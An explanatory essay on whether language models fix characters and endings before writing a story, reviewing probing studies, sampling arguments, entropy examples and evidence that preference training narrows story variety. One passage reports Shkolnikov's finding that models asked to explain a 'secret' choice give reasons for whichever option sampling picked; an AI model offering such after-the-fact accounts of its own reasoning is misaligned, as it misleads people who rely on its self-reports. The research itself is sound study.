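The results fit a fairly ordinary account, which Jung and colleagues describe in terms of constraints. After the captain cancels Ines's contract, the story has an unresolved quarrel, and quarrels in stories tend to come up again. A reader can see this from the text, and it makes another SOCIAL event more likely but does not determine which one or when. The hidden state seems to add information about the event that is about to begin.

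How much the probe adds depends on the strength of the text-only baseline it is compared with. An embedding model produces a general-purpose summary of the story and does not continue the plot. A large language model that read the story and predicted the next label would be a stronger baseline, and the researchers acknowledge that stronger text predictors have yet to be tried. A probe can also outperform the baseline when the model has not settled what happens next, because the hidden state is a better summary of the text.

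### What kind of change, but not who wins

Every reported test starts at the end of an event, when the text usually already contains a setting, some characters and at least the beginnings of a problem. Jung and colleagues saved the prompt state and used it in training, but left it out of the test.

The event study could not have used the prompt state to distinguish between stories, because all 500 stories from one model began with the same request and so shared one prompt state. Dong and colleagues could test the prompt state because each of their prompts contained a different first sentence. The event study therefore cannot show whether any part of a story is settled before the first word.

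The labels also leave out most of what a reader would call the outcome. If the captain had Ines arrested in the last sentence instead of giving her back her job, the event would still be SOCIAL. A wedding and a divorce get the same label, and a fatal wound and a miraculous recovery are both WORLD-STATE. A failed attempt gets the same label as a successful one. The researchers recorded which changes were only attempted but didn't try to predict this, partly because failed attempts made up at most 2 per cent of events.

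So even if a probe predicted all three labels perfectly, right up to the last event, we still couldn't tell from it whether Ines keeps her job. The same applies to the steering experiment by Jung and colleagues, which changed the share of SOCIAL events in OLMo's stories. They ask what kinds of development can be predicted from the hidden state, and explicitly leave open whether the model has determined what will happen.

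### Recovering later paragraphs in words

A probe with fixed labels can only detect what the researcher chose to label. Pochinkov and colleagues instead tried to turn hidden states back into sentences, which could in principle recover a detail such as who survives. They mainly used Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, and most of the texts were explanatory, such as articles and encyclopaedia entries.

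One experiment tested two ways of recovering the next paragraph from Llama's hidden states at the break between two paragraphs. The first inserted the hidden states into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and let it write. The second trained a linear map from the hidden states to an embedding of the next paragraph, which a separate decoder then turned into text. Another language model compared the results with the paragraph Llama had originally written.

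The broad subject often survived, but the details mostly did not. The trained map produced a paragraph on a related subject, or closer, in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for the inserted hidden states and 4 per cent for a blank prompt. Only 3 per cent of the paragraphs from the trained map, and 15 per cent of those from the inserted hidden states, shared details with the original at what the scoring scheme called moderate depth, compared with 79 per cent when Llama wrote the paragraph again with all the preceding text available.

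In one of their examples, Llama had written about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The trained map's reconstruction from the hidden states described a prestigious poetry conference with scholars from around the world, but placed it in Cologne in 2019. For a story, a reconstruction this rough might show that the next paragraph is about a fox on a mining station, but not whether the fox gets out.

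Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to recover an outline of the whole document from the hidden states at the line break after the request, before the model had written any of its answer. The outline matched the document's subject at least loosely in 61 per cent of cases, and the two shared at least minimal detail in 24 per cent. For a piece about the discovery of *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, the recovered outline began with the discovery of "small-scale dinosaurs".

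Even the subject match is less impressive than it looks, because the requests gave the piece's title and a vague list of topics. A map could get the subject right just by recovering the request. The researchers compared the recovered outlines with outlines made from the finished text, but not with guesses made from the request alone.

Their findings about timing are closer to those of the event study. In a test on Gemma-2-9B with pairs of paragraphs on different topics, text generated from the hidden states had an average similarity to the second paragraph of 0.12 before the break between the two and 0.48 at the break. In both studies, the hidden state carries the most information about the part of the text about to begin. A larger model might carry more detail about later parts, but the outline experiment used only the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

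### Endings

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a probe that predicts a specific ending, whether a story will end happily or sadly, or who the culprit in a mystery will be. This part of the early-fixation claim therefore hasn't been tested directly. The closest work on endings doesn't use hidden states.

*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily a reader could guess a story's ending from the text so far. At every sentence between 10 and 99 per cent of the way through, Qwen3-32B wrote 100 possible endings, and a smaller model judged whether each one matched the events in the rest of the real story. The share that didn't match measures unpredictability.

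They applied this to 320 stories by ten leading models and 261 stories from *The New Yorker*. Over the whole story, 63 per cent of the guesses were wrong for the models' stories and 77 per cent for the magazine's. The difference was much larger in the last fifth, where 22 and 61 per cent were wrong.

The exact percentages depend on a loose judgement of what counts as a match. On 600 of the guesses, the judging model's verdict matched that of the majority of three human readers 68 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than two humans agreed with each other (71 per cent). The comparison between the models and the magazine is more reliable than either figure alone, because the same judge scored both.

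A probe that predicts the ending late in a model's story would show very little, because the text has often given the ending away by then. A useful test would have to probe early in the story and compare the result with a text-only predictor at least as good as the one Sui and colleagues used.

To try to improve the stories, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a detailed plan first, with instructions on what to reveal and what to hold back at each stage, and then write the story from the plan. The share of wrong guesses in the last fifth rose from 14 to 34 per cent, even though more of the plot was laid down in advance than in the stories without a plan. A reader's failure to guess the ending is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't settled it.

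The closest result on predicting the tone of an ending comes from conversation. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions in the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as sadness or pride. They report that the strength of these directions at the last token before a reply predicts their strength during the reply. This resembles predicting a text's tone from the model's state at the end of the prompt, but the prompts strongly hinted at the tone. For example, one was a message from someone whose dog had died that morning, so a sad reply was easy to predict from the message alone.

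*Meandering on Manifolds*, a paper from the AI company Goodfire, showed that the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B follow the emotions of a short story from sentence to sentence as the model reads it. This result concerns only the part of the story already read. A model could follow the emotions of a tragedy at every step and still carry no information about whether it will end in relief.

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for internal components associated with how story-like a text is. Switching off selected components made the models' own writing less story-like, but this concerns whether a text is a narrative, not what will happen in it. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) uses a second model to read a mystery story so far and estimate how likely each suspect is to be the culprit.

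Existing methods could test this directly. Researchers could write several hundred requests for stories about a trapped miner, each with a different setting, and sample many stories from each request. They could then train a probe on the prompt state to predict whether the miner lives, and compare it with a predictor that uses only the text of the request. The shared premise would make outcomes comparable across stories, while the varied settings would give the probe different prompt states to work with. With many samples per request, the researchers could also measure how often the miner survives from the same starting point.

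## Does a probe find a decision, or only what was already likely?

Suppose a model writes a hundred stories from the same request about a trapped miner, and the miner lives in seventy of them. All hundred start from the same prompt state. A probe on that state can predict that survival is more likely, but not which thirty stories will end in the miner's death. The same limit applies to an animal's species or any other outcome that varies from sample to sample.

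### Why the prompt state can't contain the choice

The argument has four steps:

1. A model's weights stay the same while it writes, so the text so far determines its hidden states (apart from tiny rounding errors).
2. All samples from one prompt have the same text up to the end of the prompt, so they have the same prompt state.
3. If one sample contains a fox and another an owl, something must have differed between the two runs. At the end of the prompt, nothing had.
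4. The difference between the fox and the owl therefore arose later, when the software drew different tokens.

A probe can't find the random seed, the number that determines all the later draws, in the prompt state. The model doesn't receive the seed as an input, so two runs with different seeds have the same prompt state. The fox may still have been inevitable in the run as a whole, because the software had already fixed the seed.

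The argument only rules out that a choice has been made, by the end of the prompt, between outcomes that differ across samples. A great deal else could already be settled by then. For example, if every sample contains an animal that lives in the vents, that detail could be settled from the start.

It also stops applying once the texts diverge. Forty words into the story, one run may mention scratching and another hooting, so their hidden states differ too. A probe at that point may well distinguish the fox stories from the owl stories, but it could be detecting the effect of an earlier random draw. *Forking Fast* notes that in written-out reasoning, a single token sometimes shifts the outcome distribution sharply.

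Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can choose the animal in that reasoning. If the reasoning contains "the animal will be a fox", the runs no longer share a state when the story begins. A probe could then detect the fox easily, but so could anyone who read the reasoning.

### The secret number

A version of this argument came up soon after ChatGPT appeared, when the blog post *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* (2023) led to an exchange about whether ChatGPT has a plan when it starts a story. One commenter proposed a thought experiment in which a user asks ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100 and say only "Ready", then asks yes-or-no questions about the number. The commenter thought ChatGPT would not have chosen a number when it said "Ready", and expected that different questions could lead to different numbers.

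Another participant pointed out that the user keeps adding text in the game, whereas a model writing a story gets no further input. The first commenter suggested having the model write both sides of the game. The second participant agreed that sampling would still leave the number undecided, but thought the model would have something like a plan for the conversation, because some questions and numbers would be more likely than others. They agreed about the computation but disagreed about whether to call those odds a plan.

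With a language model, researchers can return to the moment after "Ready" and play the rest of the game many times. This weakens a third view, that the question isn't scientific because a model that had chosen a number and one that hadn't could give the same answers. That objection would be fair if we could play each game only once.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) ran an experiment like this on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and respond only with "DONE". He inserted the "DONE" himself, so the text was identical in every run. When he asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

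The comparison conditions are more informative, because they show that the models could answer consistently once a choice was in the text. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that answer a probability of about 99.9 per cent. In another condition, Shkolnikov selected an option by sampling and then placed it in the text. The models' later answers favoured that option in about 99 per cent of cases.

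This also offers a different explanation for an earlier result. According to Shkolnikov, Luo and colleagues asked a model about its secret at several points in a guessing game, found that its answers drifted, and concluded that its belief was changing. Shkolnikov saw similar drift when the text contained no secret, and almost none when it did. The simpler explanation is that the model had not already chosen a secret when it answered.

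A model's later answer about its choice is therefore poor evidence of what was settled earlier. The model computes that answer from text that now includes the question, so even if it always answered "7", it might have arrived at 7 only when asked. Explanations have the same problem. When Shkolnikov asked the models why they had chosen an option, they gave reasons for whichever option sampling had selected. A model that explains why it put a fox in its story may likewise be giving reasons for a character that sampling selected.

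Shkolnikov's single-author preprint tests two medium-sized models on lists of numbers, so the exact percentages may not carry over to stories. But the main point doesn't depend on them, because identical text always produces identical hidden states in any model of this kind.

### Fox, owl, rabbit or bear

Suppose a request for a story set on a mining station leads to a fox in 55 per cent of samples, an owl in 25 per cent, a rabbit in 15 per cent and a bear in 5 per cent. A probe given only the prompt state does best by predicting a fox every time, which will be right 55 per cent of the time in the long run. A bigger probe or more training data can't improve on that. Guessing each animal as often as it appears would be right only 39 per cent of the time.

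We can measure how much the request leaves open using entropy, the average uncertainty about the outcome:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a = 0.47 + 0.50 + 0.41 + 0.22 = 1.60 \text{ bits}$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of stories with animal $a$. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice between four equally likely animals has two. In this example, the request makes some animals more likely than others but leaves about 1.6 bits of uncertainty for sampling to resolve.

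If a second request, for a story set in a henhouse, leads to a fox 90 per cent of the time, and half the stories come from each request, the probe will be right 72.5 per cent of the time. Always guessing "fox" would give the same score, so the score doesn't show that the probe can use the difference between the two prompt states, even though it is well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four animals at random.

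A third request, set in a belfry, usually leads to an owl:

| Request | Fox | Owl | Rabbit | Bear | Best possible score | Bits left to sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mining station | 55% | 25% | 15% | 5% | 55% | 1.60 |
| Henhouse | 90% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 90% | 0.63 |
| Belfry | 4% | 90% | 3% | 3% | 90% | 0.63 |
| All three equally often | 50% | 40% | 7% | 4% | 78% | 0.95 on average |

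The probe can now score 78 per cent by predicting an owl for the belfry and a fox for the other two requests, compared with 50 per cent for always guessing "fox". The animal is clearly decodable, but a tenth of the henhouse stories and nearly half of the mining-station stories still have no fox. The probe has learned which animal each request favours, which it can do even if the model hasn't chosen the animal for any particular story.

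Our uncertainty about a story's animal is about 1.47 bits if we don't know which request produced the story, and 0.95 bits on average if we do. The prompt state can therefore provide at most about half a bit of information about the animal, and random sampling determines the rest.

Researchers who sample many stories from each request can calculate the best possible score for their own data, which is useful to report. A probe that scores well below it doesn't fully capture how likely each outcome is. If a probe reliably beats it on new samples, the experiment contains a mistake. For example, the researchers may have saved some of the hidden states after the story had begun.

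### When the model always takes the most probable token

Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding in their animal task, so each prompt led to exactly one sentence, and anyone could predict the animal with 100 per cent accuracy by running the model. The experiment can therefore only show how easily a simple probe can get the answer from the hidden state.

In the three-request example, no probe can be right more than 78 per cent of the time, and a probe that reaches that score is wrong only because of randomness. Under greedy decoding, however, the prompt determines every outcome, so the same score would mean that the probe had missed 22 per cent of outcomes it could in principle have predicted.

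For the mining-station request, greedy decoding would give one label and leave out the other three animals. That label might not be the most likely animal, because taking the most probable token at each step can lead to an outcome that is uncommon among samples.

Even under greedy decoding, the prompt state doesn't have to contain information about which character will appear. Suppose the story reaches "The hatch slid open and a", where "small" has a probability of 0.51 and "feathered" 0.49. Greedy decoding picks "small", which leads to a fox, while "feathered" would have led to an owl. The prompt determines this outcome, but only through the computations at every word before that point. Those computations also use the hidden states at earlier positions in the prompt, and the prompt state alone may not indicate which of two almost equally likely words will be chosen.

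In the forum exchange, one participant said that a model writing both sides of the number game would have chosen its number by the time it wrote "Ready" if it always took the most probable token. If a user asked the questions, the number could still depend on them. Nobody adds text to a story after the request, so the request determines the fox if the model always takes the most probable token. Whether that counts as a choice depends partly on how the word is defined. As Shkolnikov says, the decoding rule just applies a fixed procedure to the model's scores.

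### What a hidden state can add to the text

Call the text so far $X$, the hidden state $H$ and the animal that eventually appears $Y$. Because the weights are fixed, $H$ is a function of $X$, and this puts a limit on what it can tell us:

$$I(Y; H) \le I(Y; X)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds because anyone with the text and the weights could calculate the hidden state, so it can't contain more information about the fox than the text and weights together.

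A person who reads the request may not know that this particular model, because of its weights, tends to write about foxes. A text-only predictor trained on the model's stories can learn some of its habits, but probably not all of them. When the probes in the event study by Jung and colleagues predicted the next event better than the text-only predictors did, it was because a simple probe could extract the information more easily.

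Wu and colleagues give an extreme example of such an advantage in an artificial task. The model received a series of random numbers, and for some predictions it needed the value of $\sin(10x)$ for earlier numbers $x$. Each $x$ determines this value exactly, but their linear correlation is so close to zero that a linear probe can learn nothing about $\sin(10x)$ from $x$. After the model's first layer, a linear probe could extract $\sin(10x)$ from the hidden state. The layer had done a calculation that the probe couldn't do, without adding any information about the input.

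If a probe for the fox beats a good text-only predictor, the model has probably computed something about which animals suit the request, beyond encoding its words. But that computation could make a fox more likely than an owl without selecting either.

Probe scores also don't reliably measure how much information a hidden state contains. *Internal Planning in Language Models* notes that a probe's errors depend partly on the complexity of what it predicts, and that they need not track mutual information even in simple controlled settings. If one probe identifies the animal 60 per cent of the time and another identifies the ending 45 per cent of the time, the hidden state doesn't necessarily contain more information about the animal.

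### Useful now, or prepared for later?

If a probe can easily predict the fox from a hidden state, that information could be a by-product of predicting the next word (breadcrumbs), or the model could have computed it to help predict later words (pre-caching). Only pre-caching resembles planning, and even then the model could be preparing probabilities for several animals without having chosen one.

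Wu and colleagues' artificial task shows that training a model on immediate predictions can teach it to prepare for later ones. At each position, the correct answer was usually the current number $x$, but with probability $p$ it was the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. Calculating $\sin(10x)$ for the current number didn't help at that position but could help later. Ordinary models calculated it anyway, even when $p$ was 1 per cent and each value had only about a one-in-ten chance of ever being needed. Their errors were all below 0.1. Models trained so that later errors couldn't influence earlier computations had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

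Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model both ways on 64-token passages of ordinary text. The unrestricted version had a loss of 3.28 and the restricted version 3.40 (lower is better). If these losses are in nats, the usual unit, the restricted model gave the correct token about 11 per cent less probability on a typical prediction. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33. So the restricted model still got most of the benefit of the preceding text, using information that earlier positions had computed to predict their own next tokens.

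*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* repeated the comparison with very small models trained on TinyStories and found a much larger gap. The ordinary models had a loss of 2.53 and the restricted models 3.29, so the restricted models typically gave the correct token less than half as much probability. The models and data differ from those in the GPT-2 experiment, so we can't attribute the larger gap to fiction itself. But the result suggests that small models need some preparation to write even simple stories well.

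It is less clear what they prepare. Probes could identify parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in both kinds of model, so simple grammar doesn't seem to require preparation. Only a passage's position in the original story showed signs of pre-caching. Information about position could help a model write differently near the beginning and the end, but the experiment didn't test characters or plot outcomes.

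The same paper's evidence for breadcrumbs comes from Gemma 2. The researchers switched off individual features in the hidden state and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. The features that looked most pre-cached by this measure were less useful for predicting the next few tokens.

This is reasonable evidence about the next five tokens, but a fox may appear eighty words after the request. Information about the fox could matter a great deal when the model writes the word "fox", yet not help predict the exact identity of any of the next five tokens. The two results are also compatible, because models may need preparation to write coherent stories while most of the information that lets a probe predict the next few tokens is a by-product.

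The paper also describes a third explanation, circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation that is useful at one position may also take place where it isn't needed. Just before the animal's name, the model has to work out which animals would fit, and the shared weights alone may cause it to do a similar calculation at the end of the request. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, probes could identify the state of squares that had no effect on the next legal moves, though less well than that of squares that did. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed to this result.

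### An ending that wasn't there to find

One way to check a probe is to give it a task that should be impossible. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, built short stories from a template, choosing the name, place, object, activity and ending independently at random. The probe read the hidden state after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity and ending. Because the choices were independent, the text up to that point contained no clue to which of eight endings would follow.

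Dingeto trained small models from scratch on 120,000 of these stories. In one version, he added linear predictors during training to make the story's details easier to extract from the hidden state. In all five runs, this worked perfectly for details that had already appeared. It failed completely for the activity and the ending, and the model had nothing from which to predict the ending.

The ending was missing for a slightly different reason than in a sampled story. The template had picked it before the model read anything, and the model was reading a story rather than writing one. The experiment therefore tests the method but provides no direct evidence about how models write fiction. The important similarity is that whatever determines the ending can't affect the hidden state that the probe reads.

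Dingeto also trained a model to describe the hidden states in words, and its descriptions included an activity and an ending anyway. In one story, Mia eventually finds a bead, but in the description she finds a shell. In a test on 400 stories, 698 of the 800 statements about activities and endings were false. The 13 per cent that were true is about what we'd expect from guessing among eight options. Probes limited to judgements with at least 90 per cent confidence made none about these details.

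Some researchers try to recover a story's future as text, such as the document outlines that Pochinkov and colleagues produced. This text can fluently describe a specific ending even when the hidden state contains no information about it. Researchers can detect this by including details they know are random, as Dingeto did.

### Several animals at once

A prompt state that favours a fox may also contain information about the owl. *Internal Planning in Language Models* looks for this in tasks with more than one correct answer, such as finding a path. If a model has committed to one path, we might expect its hidden states to carry little information about the other correct paths.

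To test this, the researchers compressed groups of hidden states into a small set of codes, then counted how often particular codes occurred together. This let them estimate mutual information without training a probe to predict a chosen label. They found that the models preserved information about correct continuations that the models didn't write. The amount varied with task difficulty and model quality.

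This fits the idea that a hidden state can encode several possible futures, but it doesn't show that the model compares them and picks the best. The compression discards detail, and the researchers use their figures only to compare results within the same setting. Their method also describes averages over many examples, so it can't show which animals are still possible in a particular story. Finding a path also differs from writing a story, because a path is either correct or not, while many animals could suit the same story.

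A standard probe for the animal is trained with a single label per example, so it could easily miss that the prompt state represents several possibilities at once. A better approach would be to sample a hundred stories from each request and train the probe to predict each of the four animals' share of the stories. For the mining station, a perfect prediction would be 55, 25, 15 and 5 per cent. Accurate predictions on new requests would show that the prompt state encodes the odds, without implying that it encodes a choice.

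### Strong tendencies still matter

Someone who believes in early fixation can accept all of this and drop the word "decision". If 97 of 100 stories from a request contain a fox, then the model's weights and the request have made a fox almost certain by the time the request ends, whether or not the model selected it at a particular moment. The shared-state argument is no objection here, because the stories hardly differ in whether they contain a fox.

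This is a good reply, and it is enough for many practical uses. If a probe correctly estimates from the prompt state that a response has a 90 per cent chance of breaking a content rule, software can stop the response before the first word, without determining whether this particular run would have been harmless. Shkolnikov also accepts that a model may strongly favour one number when someone later asks for it. He objects only to treating that preference as evidence of an earlier hidden commitment.

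But an average probe score can't show that the odds are this lopsided. Suppose a probe on sampled stories is right 80 per cent of the time, the best possible score for that set of requests. Every request might lead to its most common animal in 80 per cent of stories, so that no request fixes the animal. Or 60 per cent of the requests might always lead to the same animal, while the other 40 per cent are split evenly between two. Both cases give the same average, so researchers would have to sample each request many times to tell them apart.

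## Why do one model's stories share characters and endings?

When most of the stories a model writes from one prompt have the same heroine, the prompt and the model's weights have largely determined her name before the first word. Counting characters and endings across many samples therefore estimates how likely each outcome was before the story began. Recent counts show that stories can be heavily skewed toward a few names and settings. The evidence on endings is older and weaker. Much of the narrowing seems to come from post-training, particularly preference training.

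### Elias, Mara and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave each of four models five nearly identical requests, such as "Write a story", a thousand times per request. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model. Of the 20,000 stories, 51 per cent mention a lighthouse, 26 per cent an Elias, 17 per cent a Mara and 13 per cent an Elara. At least one of eleven such words appears in 88 per cent of the stories.

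These pooled figures understate how predictable each model is. "Mara" occurs 10,718 times per million words in GPT's stories and fewer than 100 times per million in any other model's. The name appears in 3,345 of the pooled stories, and GPT wrote 5,000 stories, so probably about two-thirds of GPT's stories include a Mara. Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories and Elara mostly in OLMo's. Claude rarely uses any of the three names, but it titled 56 per cent of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

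None of this counts as fixed under a strict threshold. If a third of GPT's stories have no Mara, her name is a strong tendency that sampling often overrides. The counts also don't distinguish a heroine from a character mentioned once. A request as bare as "Write a story" leaves almost everything to the model, and although Hamilton and Mimno say they saw similar behaviour with more complex requests, they give no figures. In an informal test reported by the news site 404 Media, the software engineer Daniel May got similar stories about lighthouses and clockmakers from Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini.

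### The same developments in different words

Plots are harder to count than names, because two stories can describe the same development without sharing a word. *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman the way and the policeman tells him to give it up. The researchers cut the story just before the policeman's answer and had GPT-4 continue it 100 times. The policeman says to take the second left in 50 continuations and the second right in 18, and 16 continuations mention a bakery as a landmark.

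No continuation resembled Kafka's ending. If such endings made up 3 per cent of all outcomes, a sample of 100 would include none less than 5 per cent of the time, so their true share is probably below 3 per cent. Whether an outcome counts as fixed depends on how finely we describe it. The policeman is very unlikely to refuse to help, but the direction he gives is still open.

To measure this across whole stories, Xu and colleagues split each story into short segments and generated 20 continuations from each earlier point. GPT-4 then judged whether a continuation contained a development like the one in the segment. The echo score of segment $i$ from point $j$ is

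$$p_{i,j} \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a(s_i, C_j^k)$$

where $K$ is 20 and $a$ equals 1 if continuation $C_j^k$ contains something like segment $s_i$, and 0 otherwise. This is an estimate of that development's share of the outcome distribution at point $j$. Developments in stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3 recurred often, while those in human-written stories rarely did. Llama's plot elements also turned up in GPT-4's continuations almost as often as in Llama's own, so part of the sameness extends across models from different companies.

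D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories from ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, with two human stories and two stories by each model for every prompt. In each comparison, a judge picked which of two candidate stories had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story. For most models, when one candidate came from the same model as the reference, it won 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The exceptions were Kimi K2.5 (74 per cent) and three small OLMo models. When the reference was a human story, a second human story won only 31 per cent of the time.

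An automatic method made these judgements and agreed with human readers 82 per cent of the time on a test of 100 comparisons. The scores are relative, though. A candidate can win because the other is very different, so a score of 85 per cent doesn't mean 85 per cent of a model's stories share a plot.

### Endings are mostly happy, at least in older models

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) sorted plots written by GPT-4 and by humans by how the characters' fortunes rise and fall. Two shapes that end badly (a steady fall, and a fall, then a rise, then another fall) made up 24 per cent of the human plots but 3 per cent of GPT-4's. A steady rise made up 4 per cent of the human plots and 13 per cent of GPT-4's.

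For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) generated 11,800 stories with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, 50 for each of 236 countries. In the typical plot, someone lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition, often with a festival. The scenery varied by country, with fjords in Norway and olive trees in Palestine, but the resolution was usually the same. Some protagonists in the Indian stories want to leave the village to get an education, but even there many of them come back. Rettberg and Wigers identified this plot mainly by reading stories from selected countries, so the evidence for it is less exact than a count of names.

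Both studies used models from before 2025. The 2026 survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* describes models' stories as uniformly positive and low in emotional intensity, but it still draws on results from that period. A strong preference for happy endings would also leave much of the plot undecided. A trapped miner might almost always survive, but be rescued in one story and dig himself out in the next.

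### How a preference can become a default

The name Elias is uncommon in the training data, so its frequency there doesn't explain why models use it so often. According to Hamilton and Mimno, it occurs 2.7 times per million words in a collection of contemporary novels, 4.0 in the fiction among OLMo's pre-training data, and 52.7 in the fiction among its post-training data. In the models' stories, it occurs about 2,400 times per million words.

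Only about 4 per cent of the 78,958 stories in OLMo's post-training data contain any of the eleven words, but the share rises with each stage of training. It is 3.0 per cent in the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses. It is 8.0 per cent in the data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. It is 10.9 per cent in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage.

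Preference training can amplify a tendency far beyond its frequency in the data. In an idealised version, the model maximises a reward while paying a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The best solution gives each story $y$ the probability

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the story's reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose graders like familiar stories, so that the reward grows with the logarithm of the old probability. The formula then raises every old probability to a power. If the power is 3, the mining-station shares of 55 per cent for a fox, 25 for an owl, 15 for a rabbit and 5 for a bear become about 90, 8, 2 and less than 0.1. The uncertainty left to sampling falls from 1.60 bits to 0.55, although the graders never asked for a fox.

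This could explain why a common plot becomes even more common. It doesn't explain Elias well, since he was rare to begin with, unless an earlier stage of post-training had already made him likely. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training pushes models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are frequent in the post-training stories, and leaves them with a small stock of safe material. They haven't tested this. They also didn't generate stories with a base model, so their results don't show how often Elias would appear without post-training.

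### Four checkpoints of one model

A better test is to compare versions of one model saved after successive training stages. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo's 32-billion-parameter base model with the versions saved after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that software can check.

The study used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 written in workshops in response to prompts, and 100 from the public website StoryStar. These add up to 3,353, though an appendix gives the total as 3,500. The researchers cut each story after 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent of its sentences, and each version of the model wrote five continuations from every cut. They compared these with the rest of the original story.

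For themes, they embedded each sentence and measured the distance from one sentence to the next. They then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. The result is high when a story lingers on a subject and then jumps, and low when it moves in even steps. For feeling, a classifier labelled the main emotion in each sentence. For style, they used another embedding, designed to reflect how a sentence is written rather than what it is about. The results for *The New Yorker* were:

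| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unevenness of thematic steps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Variance in style across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
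| Variance in style among five continuations of one opening (base = 1) | – | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed most of the conflict from the stories, and direct preference optimization (DPO) halved the surprise and curiosity. Both stages made the thematic steps more even, by about the same amount. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changed very little, and both measures of style variance rose slightly after it, although Li and colleagues describe a narrowing at each stage.

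The last row is the closest to an outcome distribution, because all five continuations follow the same text. Most of the drop came with DPO. This fits the idea that preference training concentrates the distribution. However, the measure concerns style, and a model could write one story about a fox and another about an owl in the same style.

The comparison with the base model is partly confounded by the prompts, because the base model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it. When Li and colleagues gave the base model a similar instruction, its variance in style across the *New Yorker* stories fell from 3.02 to 0.70 times the human level. The variance was 0.52 times the human level after SFT and 0.34 after DPO. So most of the apparent narrowing between the base model and SFT could be due to the instruction. But the instruction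 did not make the thematic steps more even, and it removed only a small part of the base model's excess emotion.

Some of the base model's variety may also be bad writing. Its *New Yorker* continuations average about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors, which suggests rambling or broken text. Li and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more likely and may have worsened the problem. When they estimated each continuation's style from the same number of sentences, the base model's variance fell from 6.03 to 2.50 times the human level.

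Comparing the SFT and DPO versions avoids most of these problems, since both received the same instruction and wrote continuations of similar length. The StoryStar results also changed most between these two versions. The base model's style was about as varied as the human authors' (0.95), SFT made it more varied (1.45), and DPO reduced the variation to 0.31.

Li and colleagues also compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Post-training reduced the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity in all three families on all three collections. For *The New Yorker*, it fell from 68 to 39 per cent in Qwen, 68 to 35 in Llama and 55 to 33 in Gemma. These results were much closer to the human level of 41 per cent than OLMo's 21 per cent. Thematic steps became more even in every family, but the results for style were mixed.

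D K and Hatzel found a similar pattern in three versions of a smaller OLMo model. The SFT version's stories were the least alike of any model's in the study, while the DPO and reinforcement-learning versions' stories were more alike. D K and Hatzel left out the base model because it didn't write coherent stories. Yang (2026) reports a related effect in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, where post-training concentrates probability on fewer tokens early in the output.

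Together, these comparisons show that preference training is a likely cause of much of the sameness. But none measures how often a particular character or ending appears before and after that training.

### What sameness does to a probe's score

The more repetitive a model is, the more accurate a probe can seem on an unbalanced set of its stories. If two-thirds of the stories have a character named Mara, a probe that always answers "Mara" is right two-thirds of the time.

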